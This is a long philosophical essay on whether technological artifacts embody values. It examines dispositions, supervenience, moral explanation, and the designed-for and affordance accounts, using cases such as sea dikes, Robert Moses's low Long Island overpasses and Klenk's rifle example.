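This uses nearly the same words in a different order, but it no longer implies anything about the match. It specifies how to apply "soluble" only to things that have been in water. We can settle some of the other cases by adding laws. If two pieces of the same substance are always either both soluble or both insoluble, and other pieces of wood don't dissolve in water, then the match was insoluble too.

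Carnap held that if nobody has ever put any sample of a certain substance in water, we can call it neither soluble nor insoluble, because the word "soluble" doesn't yet have a meaning for it. Many philosophers thought this was reason enough not to tie the word so closely to tests. A chemist who has just made a new powder will probably assume that it is already either soluble or insoluble, and that putting some in a glass of water will show which.

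### Tests that give the wrong answer

Later philosophers tried to capture the chemist's assumption with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the simple conditional analysis. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to react in a certain way under certain conditions if and only if it would react that way if those conditions arose. A powder can therefore be soluble even if no one has tested it, and the match is not soluble because it would not have dissolved if someone had put it in water.

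But the analysis has counterexamples. A glass wrapped in thick packing material is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* the glass's disposition to break.

In other cases, the test removes the disposition it is supposed to detect. C. B. Martin imagined a live electrical wire connected to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it dead. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, but anyone who tests it by touch will find it dead. Martin also imagined the opposite device, which makes a dead wire live just before anything touches it. Philosophers call such devices *finks*. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis discusses a disc that is disposed to cause a sensation of yellow in him and points out that bringing him and the disc together might change the dispositions of either.

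Some real artifacts work in nearly the same way. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and made the engine run more cleanly during the test. On the road, the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides. An inspector who defined a clean car as one that passes the test would have had to call these cars clean.

Lewis tried to repair the analysis by proposing, roughly, that a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, if it lasted long enough, would combine with the test conditions to cause the reaction. This works for Martin's live wire, which has free electrons and would conduct if it kept whatever makes it live, but it doesn't obviously work for the wrapped glass, which keeps its brittle structure when struck and still doesn't break.

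Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is only disposed to break when struck without its packing. But then two glasses could be identical in every detail, and only one be disposed to break when struck, because the other is in a box. Anyone who thinks, as Lewis did, that a thing's dispositions depend only on what it is like in itself will find this hard to accept.

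The same disagreement can arise about a chemical plant with a careful crew. One engineer might say that the plant is dangerous and that the crew masks the danger. Another might say that the plant would be dangerous without this crew but isn't now. They would predict the same accidents under the same conditions, so a year of records would not settle which description was correct. The owner should still want to know what would happen if the crew left.

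Dispositions therefore count against any version of the premise that identifies having a property with passing a test for it, but not against the version that requires only some possible evidence. An electrician could find Martin's device and disconnect it before testing the wire, and investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road.

### Depending on the facts without being one more of them

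Pitt also asks us to point to the place in the bridge where the value is. We could likewise be asked which tile in a mosaic is the face. No tile is, but whether there is a face depends entirely on the tiles, and nobody could remove it without moving, changing or covering some of them.

Philosophers call this kind of dependence *supervenience*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* defines a set of properties A as supervening on a set B if there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. Many philosophers believe that values supervene on natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* uses the example of a bank manager who embezzles money. It seems the act could not have been right if everything else about the situation had been the same. Vayrynen (2016) extends the idea from moral values to aesthetic and prudential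 ones, and to reasons.

Whether a dike is safe depends partly on its surroundings. If two dikes are identical and the water, the storms and the people behind them are also the same, it makes no sense to say that one is safe and the other isn't. So we can think of safety as depending on physical facts without expecting it to have a weight or a location of its own.

But supervenience doesn't prove that safety is a property. R. M. Hare, whose 1952 work made supervenience prominent in ethics, thought that people use moral judgments mainly to prescribe actions rather than to describe anything. He could still insist that anyone who condemns one embezzler must condemn another whose act is the same in every respect. Supervenience also doesn't determine which value goes with which facts. Two engineers who disagree about whether one flood in a thousand years is acceptable can both accept supervenience,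 since each will judge identical dikes alike.

### Protons, cats and explanations

Critics of Pitt often point out that all observation depends on theory. Miller gives the example of J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron. Without theoretical reasoning, he says, Thomson could have reported little more than the curious behaviour of water drops near charged plates. Miller thinks we identify values in artifacts in a similar way, but with normative theories.

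In a passage quoted on MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman wrote that observations are always "theory laden", but he still thought that ethics and physics were different. He thought there could be moral observations too. Someone who sees children setting fire to a cat and thinks "that's wrong!" has made one, just as a physicist makes an observation when they see a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and think that a proton has gone past.

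Harman says the two thoughts differ in what explains them. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, because a proton made the trail. We can explain the passer-by's thought, according to the summary in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), just by saying that this person believes cruelty to animals is wrong, without adding that it really is wrong. So moral facts, unlike protons, don't seem to help explain what we observe.

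This is a much better objection than asking what values weigh. It allows for electric fields, dispositions and anything else we know only indirectly, provided they help to explain something. It also creates a problem for Miller's comparison with Thomson. Electrons explain why the drops behave as they do, and Moses's racism may explain why the bridges are low. But the racism is an attitude in a person's mind, and Pitt accepts that such attitudes exist. Harman would ask what the *wrongness* of the racism explains.

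Nicholas Sturgeon, another American philosopher, answered that moral facts do explain things, including why people act as they do and why they hold their moral beliefs. For instance, we often say that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved. Sturgeon tested such explanations by asking what would have happened if the moral fact had been different.

Suppose what the children were doing had not been wrong. Since values supervene on other facts, something else would have had to be different too. Perhaps they would have been burning a toy cat made of straw, in which case the passer-by would have seen that and not thought "that's wrong!" So the passer-by would not have had the same thought if the act had not been wrong, and the wrongness seems to matter to the explanation after all.

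Harman could object that Sturgeon should have kept the real cat and the real pain, and imagined only that causing such pain isn't wrong. The passer-by would then have thought the same thing. Sturgeon replies that this amounts to imagining that our moral theory is badly mistaken, and that we can imagine the same about physics. If physicists were badly mistaken about cloud chambers and something other than protons made those trails, our physicist would still have thought "proton". He argues that if we may assume our background theory in physics, we should be able to do so in ethics as well.

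This seems right, but Sturgeon's test may be too easy to pass. Suppose a pond freezes on a night when a good thermometer beside it reads ten degrees below zero. If the thermometer had shown ten above, the pond would not have frozen, because the night would have been warmer. Yet the reading doesn't explain the ice, since the cold explains both. Someone who agrees with Harman can say that the cat's pain likewise explains the passer-by's thought and makes the act wrong, while the wrongness itself explains nothing. Sturgeon can answer that the act is wrong *because* it causes such pain for fun, so its wrongness is not a separate effect like the thermometer reading. Whether that answer works depends on how closely moral facts are connected to the natural facts beneath them, and philosophers still disagree about this.

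A claim that a dike is safe is partly about its strength and partly about what risk is acceptable. Suppose a village stays dry through a great storm and someone says this was because the dike was safe. The dike's strength does explain why the village stayed dry, and Harman has no reason to doubt that the strength is real. But if the villagers had decided the day before to tolerate only one flood in ten thousand years, they might have had to stop calling the dike safe, and the village would still have stayed dry. The standard of acceptable risk therefore doesn't explain why the village stayed dry. It may explain why the council later raises the dike, but Harman would say that the council's belief in the standard is enough to explain that.

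So the premise that embodied values must be identifiable is false if it requires direct observation or a test we can already perform. If it requires only that some evidence could bear on whether an artifact embodies a value, it may well be true. But then Pitt needs to show that no evidence could bear on whether a dike is safe, and looking for colours on a blueprint doesn't show that. Harman's argument gives him a better premise, that we have no reason to believe in values that explain nothing. Even this would not establish that artifacts cannot embody values, only that we have no reason to believe they do.

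If Harman's argument succeeds, it also applies beyond artifacts, counting against the wrongness of murder as much as against the badness of the gun. Pitt can accept this, because he thinks values are endorsements in people's minds, and endorsements explain a great deal. But people who say that guns are neutral usually also want to say that murdering someone with one is wrong. They can't use Harman's argument against the gun without explaining why it doesn't apply to the murder.

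## Values as what an artifact was designed to serve

Pitt looked at a bridge and saw bricks, stones and pavement, but no values. His list also leaves out what the bridge is for. Heyndels thinks this omission was Pitt's mistake, because a purely physical description of an artifact is always incomplete.

A physicist studying a water pump with a worn seal could record the shape, mass and motion of every part and explain exactly why water runs back past the seal. The record might be complete as physics and still not include the fact that the pump is broken. The laws of physics apply to worn seals just as they do to new ones. The pump is broken because it doesn't raise water as it is supposed to, and physics doesn't describe what things are supposed to do.

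The idea comes from Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, who wrote in 2006 that artifacts have a *dual nature*. An artifact is a physical structure with a function, and we can't explain the function without mentioning what people want to do with the artifact. Kroes says there is a "logical gap" between the physical and functional descriptions. Heyndels grants that a physicalist may still find a way to close it, but he thinks the burden of proof is on the physicalist, because engineers describe things by their functions all the time.

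So Pitt's questions about weight and colour would have missed at least one ordinary fact about the bridge. But this doesn't yet show that artifacts can have values. A broken pump fails to do what a pump should do, but that "should" is no more moral than the "good" in "good saw". Kafka's torture machine could also break down, and repairing it would not be kind.

### The designed-for account

Kroes and van de Poel try to get from function to value by way of design. On their account, an artifact embodies a value when three things are true:

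1. Its designers designed it to serve that value.
2. Proper use of it, in suitable circumstances, does serve the value.
3. It serves the value *because* they designed it to.

The word "because" excludes lucky accidents. Suppose an inventor designs a magnetic bracelet to save swimmers from drowning. The magnets do nothing, but the strap happens to be made of cork, which keeps people afloat. The inventor designed the bracelet for safety and it makes swimmers safer, but not because of the design.

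Van de Poel tests the account on four cases, one of which is a sea dike. Engineers design the dike to protect people from floods, and a sound dike does so. It therefore embodies safety. A defender of neutrality might object that holding back water is only a means to safety, which would give the dike only instrumental value. Kroes and van de Poel reply, in a passage that Miller quotes, that protection from flooding can hardly be distinguished from safety with regard to flooding. They contrast the dike with a knife, whose function is cutting. Cutting bread may contribute to someone's health, but health is a further result and not part of what knives are for.

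This contrast depends a good deal on how the dike's function is worded. A dike around an empty marsh holds back water without making anyone safe, so if the function of a dike is "holding back water", safety is a further result of that function too. Kroes and van de Poel need the function to be "protecting people from floods". That seems a fair description of what most dike builders intend, but it already includes the value of safety.

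Van de Poel also uses the bread knife as an example of a thing that people can misuse. It can kill, but its makers didn't design it for killing, so it doesn't embody killing. If being able to kill were enough, almost any heavy or sharp object would embody killing. A faulty pacemaker doesn't embody the patient's well-being, even though its designers meant it to serve that value, because it doesn't work.

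The fourth case is a recommender system, a program that chooses what to show people next. Suppose a company designs one to please its customers, and it regularly shows them only opinions they already hold, some of which are false. Since nobody designed it to do that, it doesn't embody untruth. Van de Poel admits that this conclusion may seem wrong.

Unintended harms are awkward for the view that an artifact's values are those it was designed to serve, because many complaints about technology concern such harms. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner gives the example of buses, buildings and pavements that kept disabled Americans out of public life. He attributes this more to long neglect than to anyone's intention. He also discusses a tomato-harvesting machine from the University of California, which cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in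 California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two researchers who studied the case concluded that the machine's developers had not wanted these effects. Winner nevertheless calls the harvester an embodiment of a social order that rewards some people and punishes others.

Van de Poel could cover these cases by dropping the design requirement, but then the bread knife would embody killing. He suggests instead that once a harm occurs regularly, the designers have a duty to prevent it, and so to design for the opposite value. We can then say that the recommender fails to embody truthfulness without saying that it embodies untruth.

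This isn't very satisfying, because a sponge also fails to embody truthfulness. Unlike the sponge, the recommender misleads people and has makers who ought to do something about it. We can say both of those things without mentioning embodied values.

### Intended, embodied and realized value

Van de Poel distinguishes between the value designers aim at (*intended* value), the value their design can deliver in proper use (*embodied* value), and the value that results in practice (*realized* value). He thinks people who ask whether a technology respects some value should usually be asking about embodied value.

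The pacemaker example shows that designers' aims are not enough to establish an artifact's values. Results can also mislead. A single fatal accident doesn't by itself make a self-driving car unsafe, since it may have come from a freak event or misuse. Good aims are a reason to think well of the designers and a year without accidents is a reason to be grateful, but neither is enough to show someone choosing a car that it is safe.

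The distinction also helps to identify what needs fixing when something goes wrong. For example, if children get into medicine bottles because parents leave the childproof caps off, the manufacturer should try to change what parents do. If small children can open the caps, the manufacturer should change the design. If the caps keep children out but patients with arthritis can't open them either, the designers may have to add the patients' independence to their aims.

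Much depends on what counts as proper use. Van de Poel appeals to a *use plan*, an account of how to use the artifact to achieve its purpose, which designers pass on to users through manuals, labels or custom. But a manufacturer shouldn't be able to make a dangerous heater safe by printing "never leave unattended" on the box. If nearly everyone leaves heaters unattended, a heater that is safe only under constant watch is not very safe. So proper use has to be something real users can be expected to manage, and deciding what that is takes some judgment.

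### Identical things with different values

The philosopher Michael Klenk has raised several objections to the designed-for account, which he wants to replace with one based on what artifacts allow people to do.

One problem is that we can't tell what a designer intended by looking at the artifact. A designer who chooses wood for a handle may want to save money, buy locally, make the handle pleasant to hold or avoid a material that harms people's health. The handle looks the same in every case. Klenk argues that if values depend on intentions, we will often be unable to tell which values an artifact embodies.

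This objection is weak as it stands, because designers often write down their aims. Klenk accepts that such documents help when they survive. He then imagines a designer who records her aims for a prototype, and a second maker who copies it exactly but records quite different aims of their own. On the designed-for account, the two objects could embody different values even though no one could tell them apart by inspecting them.

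That is less absurd than it sounds. The daughter refused to swap her dead mother's wedding ring for an exact copy, even though those two objects also differed only in their history.

The view that an artifact's values are those it was designed to serve is harder to believe in the case of safety. Suppose engineers designed a dike to protect one village, and a contractor copied it for another village to collect a subsidy, without caring whether it protected anyone. The two villages are equally safe, so if only the first dike embodies safety, the villagers have no reason to care whether their dike embodies it.

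Kroes and van de Poel could reply that the contractor copied the dike *as a dike*, and so took over its purpose along with its shape. That would cover most copies, but not a natural ridge of clay with the same shape, which would keep a village behind it just as safe. So "this is safe" and "this embodies safety" seem to be different claims, and the designed-for account is about the second. The account fits best when we want to give someone credit or blame, as when we say that a bridge embodies its builder's racism.

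Klenk also raises what he calls the "original sin" objection, that embodied values could never change. If an artifact gets its values from its designers, it has them from the start and can lose them only by ceasing to work. Yet people often find new purposes for artifacts. Religious groups, for instance, have used portable cassette players to listen to sermons, a use the manufacturers did not have in mind.

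Van de Poel answers that users can be designers too. Someone who works out a new way of using a thing and teaches it to others has made a new use plan, and Van de Poel counts this as redesign even if nobody has touched the hardware. Privately using a cassette player as a paperweight doesn't count. But the preacher who gives out tapes and tells people how to listen to them has in effect redesigned the cassette player, which may now embody a value it didn't before.

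The answer meets the objection but brings the view closer to the claim that artifacts are value-neutral. If an artifact is a physical structure together with a use plan, then two physically identical players can embody different values because people have different plans for them. Defenders of neutrality similarly hold that the object stays the same and the values come from what people do with it. Van de Poel can insist that the plan is part of the artifact, but then the two sides may disagree mainly about what the word "artifact" covers.

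### Four kinds of function

Heyndels tries to keep what is right in the designed-for account while allowing for change and unintended harm. He begins with two distinctions philosophers draw between functions. The first is between aetiological and system functions. An *aetiological* function explains why a thing exists or why people keep making it, as turning lights on and off explains why there are light switches. A *system* function is a contribution to a larger whole, such as what a battery does for a car. The second distinction is between intended and unintended functions, and it applies to both kinds.

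| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Explains why the artifact exists** | A dike protects people from floods | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, though nobody in the tribe thinks of it that way |
| **Contributes to a larger system** | The same dike works with canals and pumping stations to control flooding | A camera that follows white faces but not black ones adds to existing inequality |

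The relevant intentions can be those of later users as well as the original designer. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel didn't intend dynamite to kill people, but others have used it for that, and their purposes help explain why people kept making it. Heyndels uses this point to answer Klenk. He thinks that if an artifact has a wicked original purpose but most of its later uses are good, we can say that it now embodies a different value.

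Judging what an artifact serves by its most frequent use can give odd results. An office may use its fire extinguisher every day to hold a door open and never to put out a fire, but it would be strange to conclude that the extinguisher has stopped serving safety.

Functions matter to Heyndels mainly because we know how to identify them. Biologists discover what hearts and beaks are for. Historians read letters and minutes to learn why people built things, and anthropologists can discover what a totem pole does for a tribe even if the tribe has never thought about it. Heyndels argues that anyone who says functions are unidentifiable must reject all this research. He adds that if we can identify functions, we can identify values from artifacts, which would make Pitt's second premise false.

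His claim about functions is convincing, but the step from functions to values needs more care. Suppose a historian proves from council minutes that the council put bars on a bus-stop bench to stop homeless people from sleeping there. Two readers accept the historian's account. One thinks the bench is cruel, and the other thinks bus-stop benches should be for people waiting for buses. They agree about the function of the bars but disagree about whether it is a bad one, and further evidence from the minutes wouldn't settle that disagreement.

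Whether the step works depends on what we are claiming. If "the bridge embodies racism" means that someone built it to serve a racist aim and that it does serve that aim, then evidence about the aim and the bridge is enough. But if we say that the bench is unjust, we also need a view about what people owe to each other, which the historian can't get from the archive. Heyndels is right that intentions can be objects of moral approval or disapproval, but we have to make that moral judgment ourselves after research has established what the intention was.

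A further difficulty is that artifacts have so many unintended system functions. Heyndels points out that the water bottle on someone's desk contributes to its owner's health and also, very slightly, to a sports club and the world economy. Pitt would say this proves his point that there are too many values. Heyndels concentrates on functions that add to harmful inequality. This is sensible, but we have to know which inequalities are harmful before we can select those functions.

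The camera may be simpler to describe. It is supposed to follow faces, and for some people it doesn't. It is broken for those people in the same sense as the pump with the worn seal, and we can find this out by testing it on different faces. We still need a moral view to say that a company shouldn't sell a camera that works only for white people, but it isn't a very controversial one.

### Features with no innocent explanation

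Miller proposes a test that doesn't ask what was in anybody's head. On his principle, an artifact embodies a value if:

- it has a function that is laden with that value,
- it needs certain physical features to perform the function effectively, and
- there is no other reasonable justification for its having those features.

The clause about justification matters most. A bread knife needs a sharp edge to be an effective weapon, but it also needs one to cut bread, so the edge doesn't count against the knife.

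Miller draws on Eric Katz's 2005 study of the Nazi death camps. Katz found that, unlike the furnaces in ordinary crematoria, those in the camps had extra chambers to burn bodies faster, mixed the ashes of different people, and lacked the ornament mourners would expect. The designers of the gas chambers aimed for efficient killing and secrecy. Katz concludes that the engineers designed the evil into the structures themselves. A city in an epidemic might want to burn bodies quickly, but it would have no use for the gas chambers, and there is no innocent reason for all these features together.

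Other cases are less clear. Winner describes metal-moulding machines that Cyrus McCormick II installed in his Chicago factory in the mid-1880s, at an estimated cost of $500,000. McCormick was fighting the moulders' union and wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men". Unskilled workers could operate the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more than before. The company abandoned the machines after three years, when they had already helped to destroy the union. They look hard to justify on any other ground, but they were new and largely untested, so an owner with no quarrel with the union might reasonably have hoped that they would save money. Whether they meet the clause depends on whether we judge them by what an owner could have expected or by the results.

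A bigger problem is that a justification isn't always the real reason. The council could say that the bars on its bench help old people to stand up. If that is reasonable, the principle doesn't apply to the bench, even if nobody at the meeting mentioned old people. Miller allows for this by calling his condition sufficient but not necessary, and he accepts that the camera doesn't meet it. But a designer can nearly always think of a respectable reason afterwards, so the principle will rarely apply outside cases as extreme as the death camps.

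### The Long Island overpasses

The low bridges over the Long Island parkways are a good test of these accounts because people have argued for decades about why the bridges were built so low. Winner wrote that there are about two hundred of them, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and that buses were twelve feet tall. He took his account of Moses's motives from Robert Caro's 1974 biography, *The Power Broker*.

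Caro's main witness was Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses from early on. Shapiro said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced the story to two conversations, one with Shapiro and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, and found no earlier source. Koppelman had noticed the low bridges while driving and measured one at eleven feet. He was sure he knew what Moses had intended, but he had inferred it from the height, which leaves Shapiro as the only witness to Moses's intention.

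Joerges also reports simpler explanations from American civil engineers for the low bridges. Trucks and buses weren't allowed on the parkways anyway, and higher bridges would have cost a lot more. The ban predated Moses and went back to the nineteenth century, when parkways were long parks with carriage drives through them. Joerges could find only one exception in the country in Moses's time, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon.

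Shapiro gave a reason why Moses would want low bridges even if the law already kept buses out: "you could change the legislation. You can't change a bridge after it's up" (quoted from Caro's book in Ein Habar 2023, *Path Dependence*). This makes the story coherent, but Shapiro is also the source for the rest of it.

Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, replied to Joerges by treating the story of Moses's bridges as an urban legend. They thought nobody was close to establishing what Moses had intended, and called the story "essentially inconcludeable". Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, answered that Moses's intentions had never been important to his argument. He had objected to the use of the bridges as a parable, and he presented his own version of the story as also open to dispute.

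In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a professor at Cornell, compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 structures on other parkways of the period. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) quotes the journalist Glenn Kessler's summary that clearances on the Southern State were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the eastbound average as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and reports that four of the bridges had clearances under eight feet.

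This is the best physical evidence for Shapiro's story. The ban on commercial traffic can't explain the difference, because the other parkways had the same ban. Cost might explain it. According to an article from the Manhattan Institute, the historian Kenneth Jackson said that Caro was wrong and that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, had attributed the height to cost. The dispute over motive therefore rests largely on conflicting accounts from two of Moses's associates, Shapiro and Vollmer, with Campanella's figures giving some support to Shapiro's.

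The figures may support him less than they seem to. A twelve-foot bus is about three feet too tall for the average bridge on the Southern State. But Route Fifty's *New York State 'Bridge Strikes' Prompt New Detection Systems* (2015) reports that stone arch bridges on parkways in the lower Hudson Valley, which includes Westchester, tend to clear only 8 to 11 feet, so the same bus wouldn't fit under those either. Moses could have stopped twelve-foot buses by copying the usual design, so stopping them doesn't explain why he built his bridges lower than other people's. He might have wanted to stop smaller buses too, or to leave no doubt.

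The bridges can stop a bus, whatever Moses intended. In April 2018, a driver who didn't know about the parkways crashed a bus full of students into an overpass on the Southern State Parkway. Ein Habar reports that the crash seriously injured six people and caused lesser injuries to 37 others.

But stopping buses on one road doesn't necessarily keep people off a beach. Long Island already had a railway and many ordinary roads. The Manhattan Institute article reports that in the summer of 1937 the North Shore Bus Company published a schedule with several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. This counts against the claim that the bridges cut bus passengers off from the beach, but less against Caro's account, which was that buses had to take local roads and that this made the trip long and tiring.

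Caro also described more direct methods. In a passage that NYC Urbanism quotes, he wrote that buses needed permits to enter state parks and that black groups found these very hard to get. Moses also blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach. If these reports are right, they are evidence of Moses's attitudes, perhaps better evidence than the bridges. They also make it harder to say what the bridges achieved, because a refused permit would have stopped even a bus that had found a way around them.

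Joerges reports that Jones Beach remained largely white even after many more black families owned cars, though he relied partly on correspondents' accounts. He also quotes a 1951 report in which Moses complained that an 80-cent fare was driving low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island. Fares, permits, the missing railway and the slow roads all discouraged the same people, so isolating the effect of the bridges would require detailed records of who travelled and who stayed at home, rather than just a count of black visitors to the beach.

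The evidence that the bridges can stop buses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the claims about motive and effect. On the designed-for account, the bridges embody racial exclusion only if Moses intended it and they serve that aim. They may well embody it if Shapiro was telling the truth, but not if Vollmer was. Heyndels could say that the bridges helped to exclude people without cars even if the only motive was to save money, but he would need evidence that they had this effect.

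A low bridge over a road closed to buses is cheaper than a high one, and that is a reasonable justification for building it low even if Moses never thought about the money. Miller's principle therefore doesn't cover his own best-known example of embodied values, and he has to rely on what Moses told Shapiro. But a passenger on the 1937 bus from Flushing would have had the same slow journey whatever Moses had said.

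## Values as what an artifact allows people to do

That passenger would have complained about what the road let people on buses do, not about anybody's motives. Michael Klenk thinks we should look for an artifact's values in what it lets people do. He considers which actions the artifact makes possible or easy, for whom, and whether we have reason to welcome that. He leaves out the designers' intentions, which he thinks are often impossible to know.

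The psychologist James Gibson called such possibilities *affordances* in 1977, a noun he made up from the verb "to afford". He used it for what an animal's surroundings offer it, "either for good or ill". A surface affords sitting if it is flat, level, rigid, large enough and about knee-high. A child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the same stool can afford sitting to one but not the other. Don Norman, who introduced the term to designers, added that most chairs also afford lifting, but not to people too weak to lift them.

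An affordance therefore depends on both the chair and the person, but not on whether anyone sits down. An empty chair in a locked room still has the affordance of sitting for people of the right size.

Gibson also thought that affordances were values. Crippen and Klement (2020), in *Architectural Values, Political Affordances and Selective Permeability*, quote him as saying that safeties and dangers are properties of things in relation to an observer and "are not subjective values". A cliff edge is dangerous to a walker and harmless to a gull, whatever either feels about it. But a defender of neutrality could agree that the danger doesn't depend on feelings and still call it a fact about cliffs and walkers rather than a value. We need an account of how such facts are connected to values.

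### Klenk's account

Klenk proposes that an artifact *x* embodies a value *V* if and only if:

- *x* affords an ability *A* to a set of subjects *S* in conditions *C*, and
- there is reason to respond positively to *A* (a positive value) or negatively to *A* (a negative value).

Klenk's main example is the AK-47 rifle. *x* is the rifle, *S* might be most adults, *C* the ordinary circumstances in which people have loaded rifles, and *A* the ability to kill easily. The rifle gives people this ability because someone who chose to kill with it would have a good chance of succeeding. We have moral reasons to oppose giving people that ability, so Klenk concludes that the rifle is morally bad, even if its owner never fires it.

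The definition has a gap because *V* isn't in either condition. We can use the conditions to show that a comfortable chair has some positive value, but not that the value is comfort rather than fairness. The obvious fix is to say that *V* is whichever value gives us the reason. A childproof cap then embodies safety because safety is our reason for wanting medicine bottles that small children can't open.

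### A bench with dividers

Suppose a town fits metal dividers to the bench at a bus stop. We can apply the account to two groups of people who might use the bench.

| | People waiting for a bus | People with nowhere to sleep |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions** | Daytime, a short wait | Night, with the shelters full |
| **Ability** | Sitting in a space of one's own | Lying down |
| **Does the bench afford it?** | Yes | No, the dividers are in the way |
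| **Is there reason to favour the ability?** | Yes | Yes, at least until there is a bed elsewhere |

The bench embodies a modest positive value for the people waiting. The account gives no result for people with nowhere to sleep, because it covers only abilities that an artifact affords, and this bench doesn't afford lying down. We can't fix this just by adding that failing to afford something good is bad, since a lamp post doesn't afford lying down either and isn't bad for that reason.

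One solution is to look at a different group, the council. The dividers let the council keep people from sleeping at the stop, with no need to pay a guard. If we have reason to oppose the council having that ability, the bench embodies a negative value after all.

Another solution is to count what an artifact prevents as well as what it allows. Crippen and Klement do this by defining political affordances as "openings and closures" for political action. They call a place *selectively permeable* if it is open to some people and closed to others. One of their examples is the Mosquito, a device that makes a high-pitched noise, usually between 17.5 and 18.5 kilohertz. Generally, only people under about 25 can hear it, and they find it annoying or even painful. A shopping centre can use it to drive teenagers away while most older customers notice nothing.

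To identify a closure, we need to compare the artifact with an alternative. The bench closes off lying down, which the same bench without dividers would allow. The lamp post closes off nothing compared with a bare pavement.

Crippen and Klement also suggest that barriers seem more forbidding to people who are exhausted, and so affect homeless people more than others. They base this on experiments in which fatigue and sadness made slopes look steeper. Findings about slopes are weak support for a claim about park walls. The argument about the bench doesn't depend on this claim, because the dividers would stop a well-rested person too.

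On either solution, the bench has a positive value for one group and a negative value for another, and the account provides no way to weigh them. This seems acceptable, because councillors who argue about such a bench usually agree about what it lets each group do, and we shouldn't expect a definition of "embodies" to settle the rest of their argument.

### The five-step argument

Klenk supports his account with an argument in five steps:

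1. Artifacts embody affordances.
2. Affordances are response-dependent properties.
3. So artifacts embody response-dependent properties.
4. Response-dependent properties are values.
5. Therefore artifacts embody values.

Step 1 is hard to deny if "embody" just means "have". It doesn't identify anything distinctive about artifacts, since a fallen log allows people to sit just as a bench does, but Klenk doesn't need it to.

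Step 2 depends on an unusual use of a technical term. Philosophers normally call a property *response-dependent* if its definition mentions the response a thing would draw from certain subjects in certain conditions. For example, one might define redness by how things look to normal observers in normal light. Klenk's definition is much broader. It mentions no response and requires only that the property depend on attributes of the thing and its context. A dike's being higher than the church door depends on the dike and the door, so it would qualify. "Response-dependent" here means little more than "relational", so step 2 is true but not very informative.

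Klenk mainly wants step 2 to show that affordances exist even when nobody uses them. He gives the example of Europeans stranded in Greenland who didn't know how to hunt with the local tools. He says the tools still afforded hunting, but the Europeans couldn't take advantage of it. Yet he also says that a post-box affords posting letters only given some background knowledge. It would be more consistent to say that the tools afforded hunting only to people who had learned to use them, just as a heavy chair affords lifting only to strong people.

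Step 4 is false on Klenk's definition, since being higher than the church door isn't a value. He doesn't seem to believe it either. Later in the paper, he writes that his account says response-dependent properties of artifacts are *valuable*, not that values are such properties. That is a different claim, since sharpness is valuable in a knife but isn't a value in the way that fairness is.

If we correct step 4 to say that some of these properties are valuable, it follows only that artifacts have some valuable properties, not that they embody values. A missile's poor aim is good for the city it misses, but that doesn't mean the missile embodies the city's safety. To conclude that artifacts embody values, Klenk has to add that an artifact embodies a value whenever it has an affordance that we have reason to favour or oppose. But this is the account he was arguing for, so the argument can't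 persuade anyone who doubts it.

He also has to show that affordances can have final value and not just instrumental value, so he compares them with a person's dispositions. Being truthful seems good in itself, even in someone who has no occasion to show it, and enabling people to kill might likewise be bad in itself, even if nobody kills.

The comparison isn't very convincing for the rifle. Truthfulness matters partly because it belongs to someone's character, and a rifle has no character. If a rifle rusts away in a locked cupboard, the natural complaint is about the risk that someone might have used it. The comparison may work better for good affordances. A ramp gives a wheelchair user the freedom to enter the library, and she may value that freedom for its own sake even in weeks when she stays at home.

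### The rifle in space and the spoon

Klenk considers a rifle that someone has sent into outer space, where no human will ever use it again. He initially answers that the rifle still allows killing, because a person who had it in the right circumstances could kill with it, and so it keeps its negative value.

Almost anything affords killing in the right circumstances, which is a problem for this answer. Klenk mentions the 2008 comic film *The Horribly Slow Murderer with the Extremely Inefficient Weapon*, in which a murder with a spoon takes many years. If affording killing were enough to give an artifact a negative value, every spoon would embody the same negative value as a rifle, and every artifact would embody a vast number of other values. Klenk accepts that this would count against his account. It would also support Pitt's complaint that artifacts contain too many values for any to be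 worth naming.

His solution is to describe affordances more precisely and to grade them. Killing easily in any weather is a different affordance from killing with great difficulty on sunny days. He suggests three questions about any artifact and action:

- How many people will be able to perform the action with this artifact?
- How likely are they to succeed in normal circumstances, if they try?
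- How normal are the circumstances in which this happens?

Suppose that half of the people who tried to kill someone with a rifle would succeed, but only one in a million of those who tried with a spoon. The spoon's negative value would then be too slight to need mentioning. This seems a good reply to Pitt, because we can still identify an artifact's largest value even if it also has many slight ones.

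The word "normal" causes more difficulty. Klenk admits that there is little hope of defining it without value judgments, and he hopes that a tacit understanding, guided by our practical interests, will be enough. But sometimes the abnormal case matters most. We fear a nuclear missile because of what would happen if it were launched, but it normally sits in its silo and very few people can launch it, so it scores low on two of the three questions. Klenk treats whether an ability is good or bad as a separate question, so he could say that the missile's destructiveness outweighs its low scores, but he doesn't explain how to combine the two.

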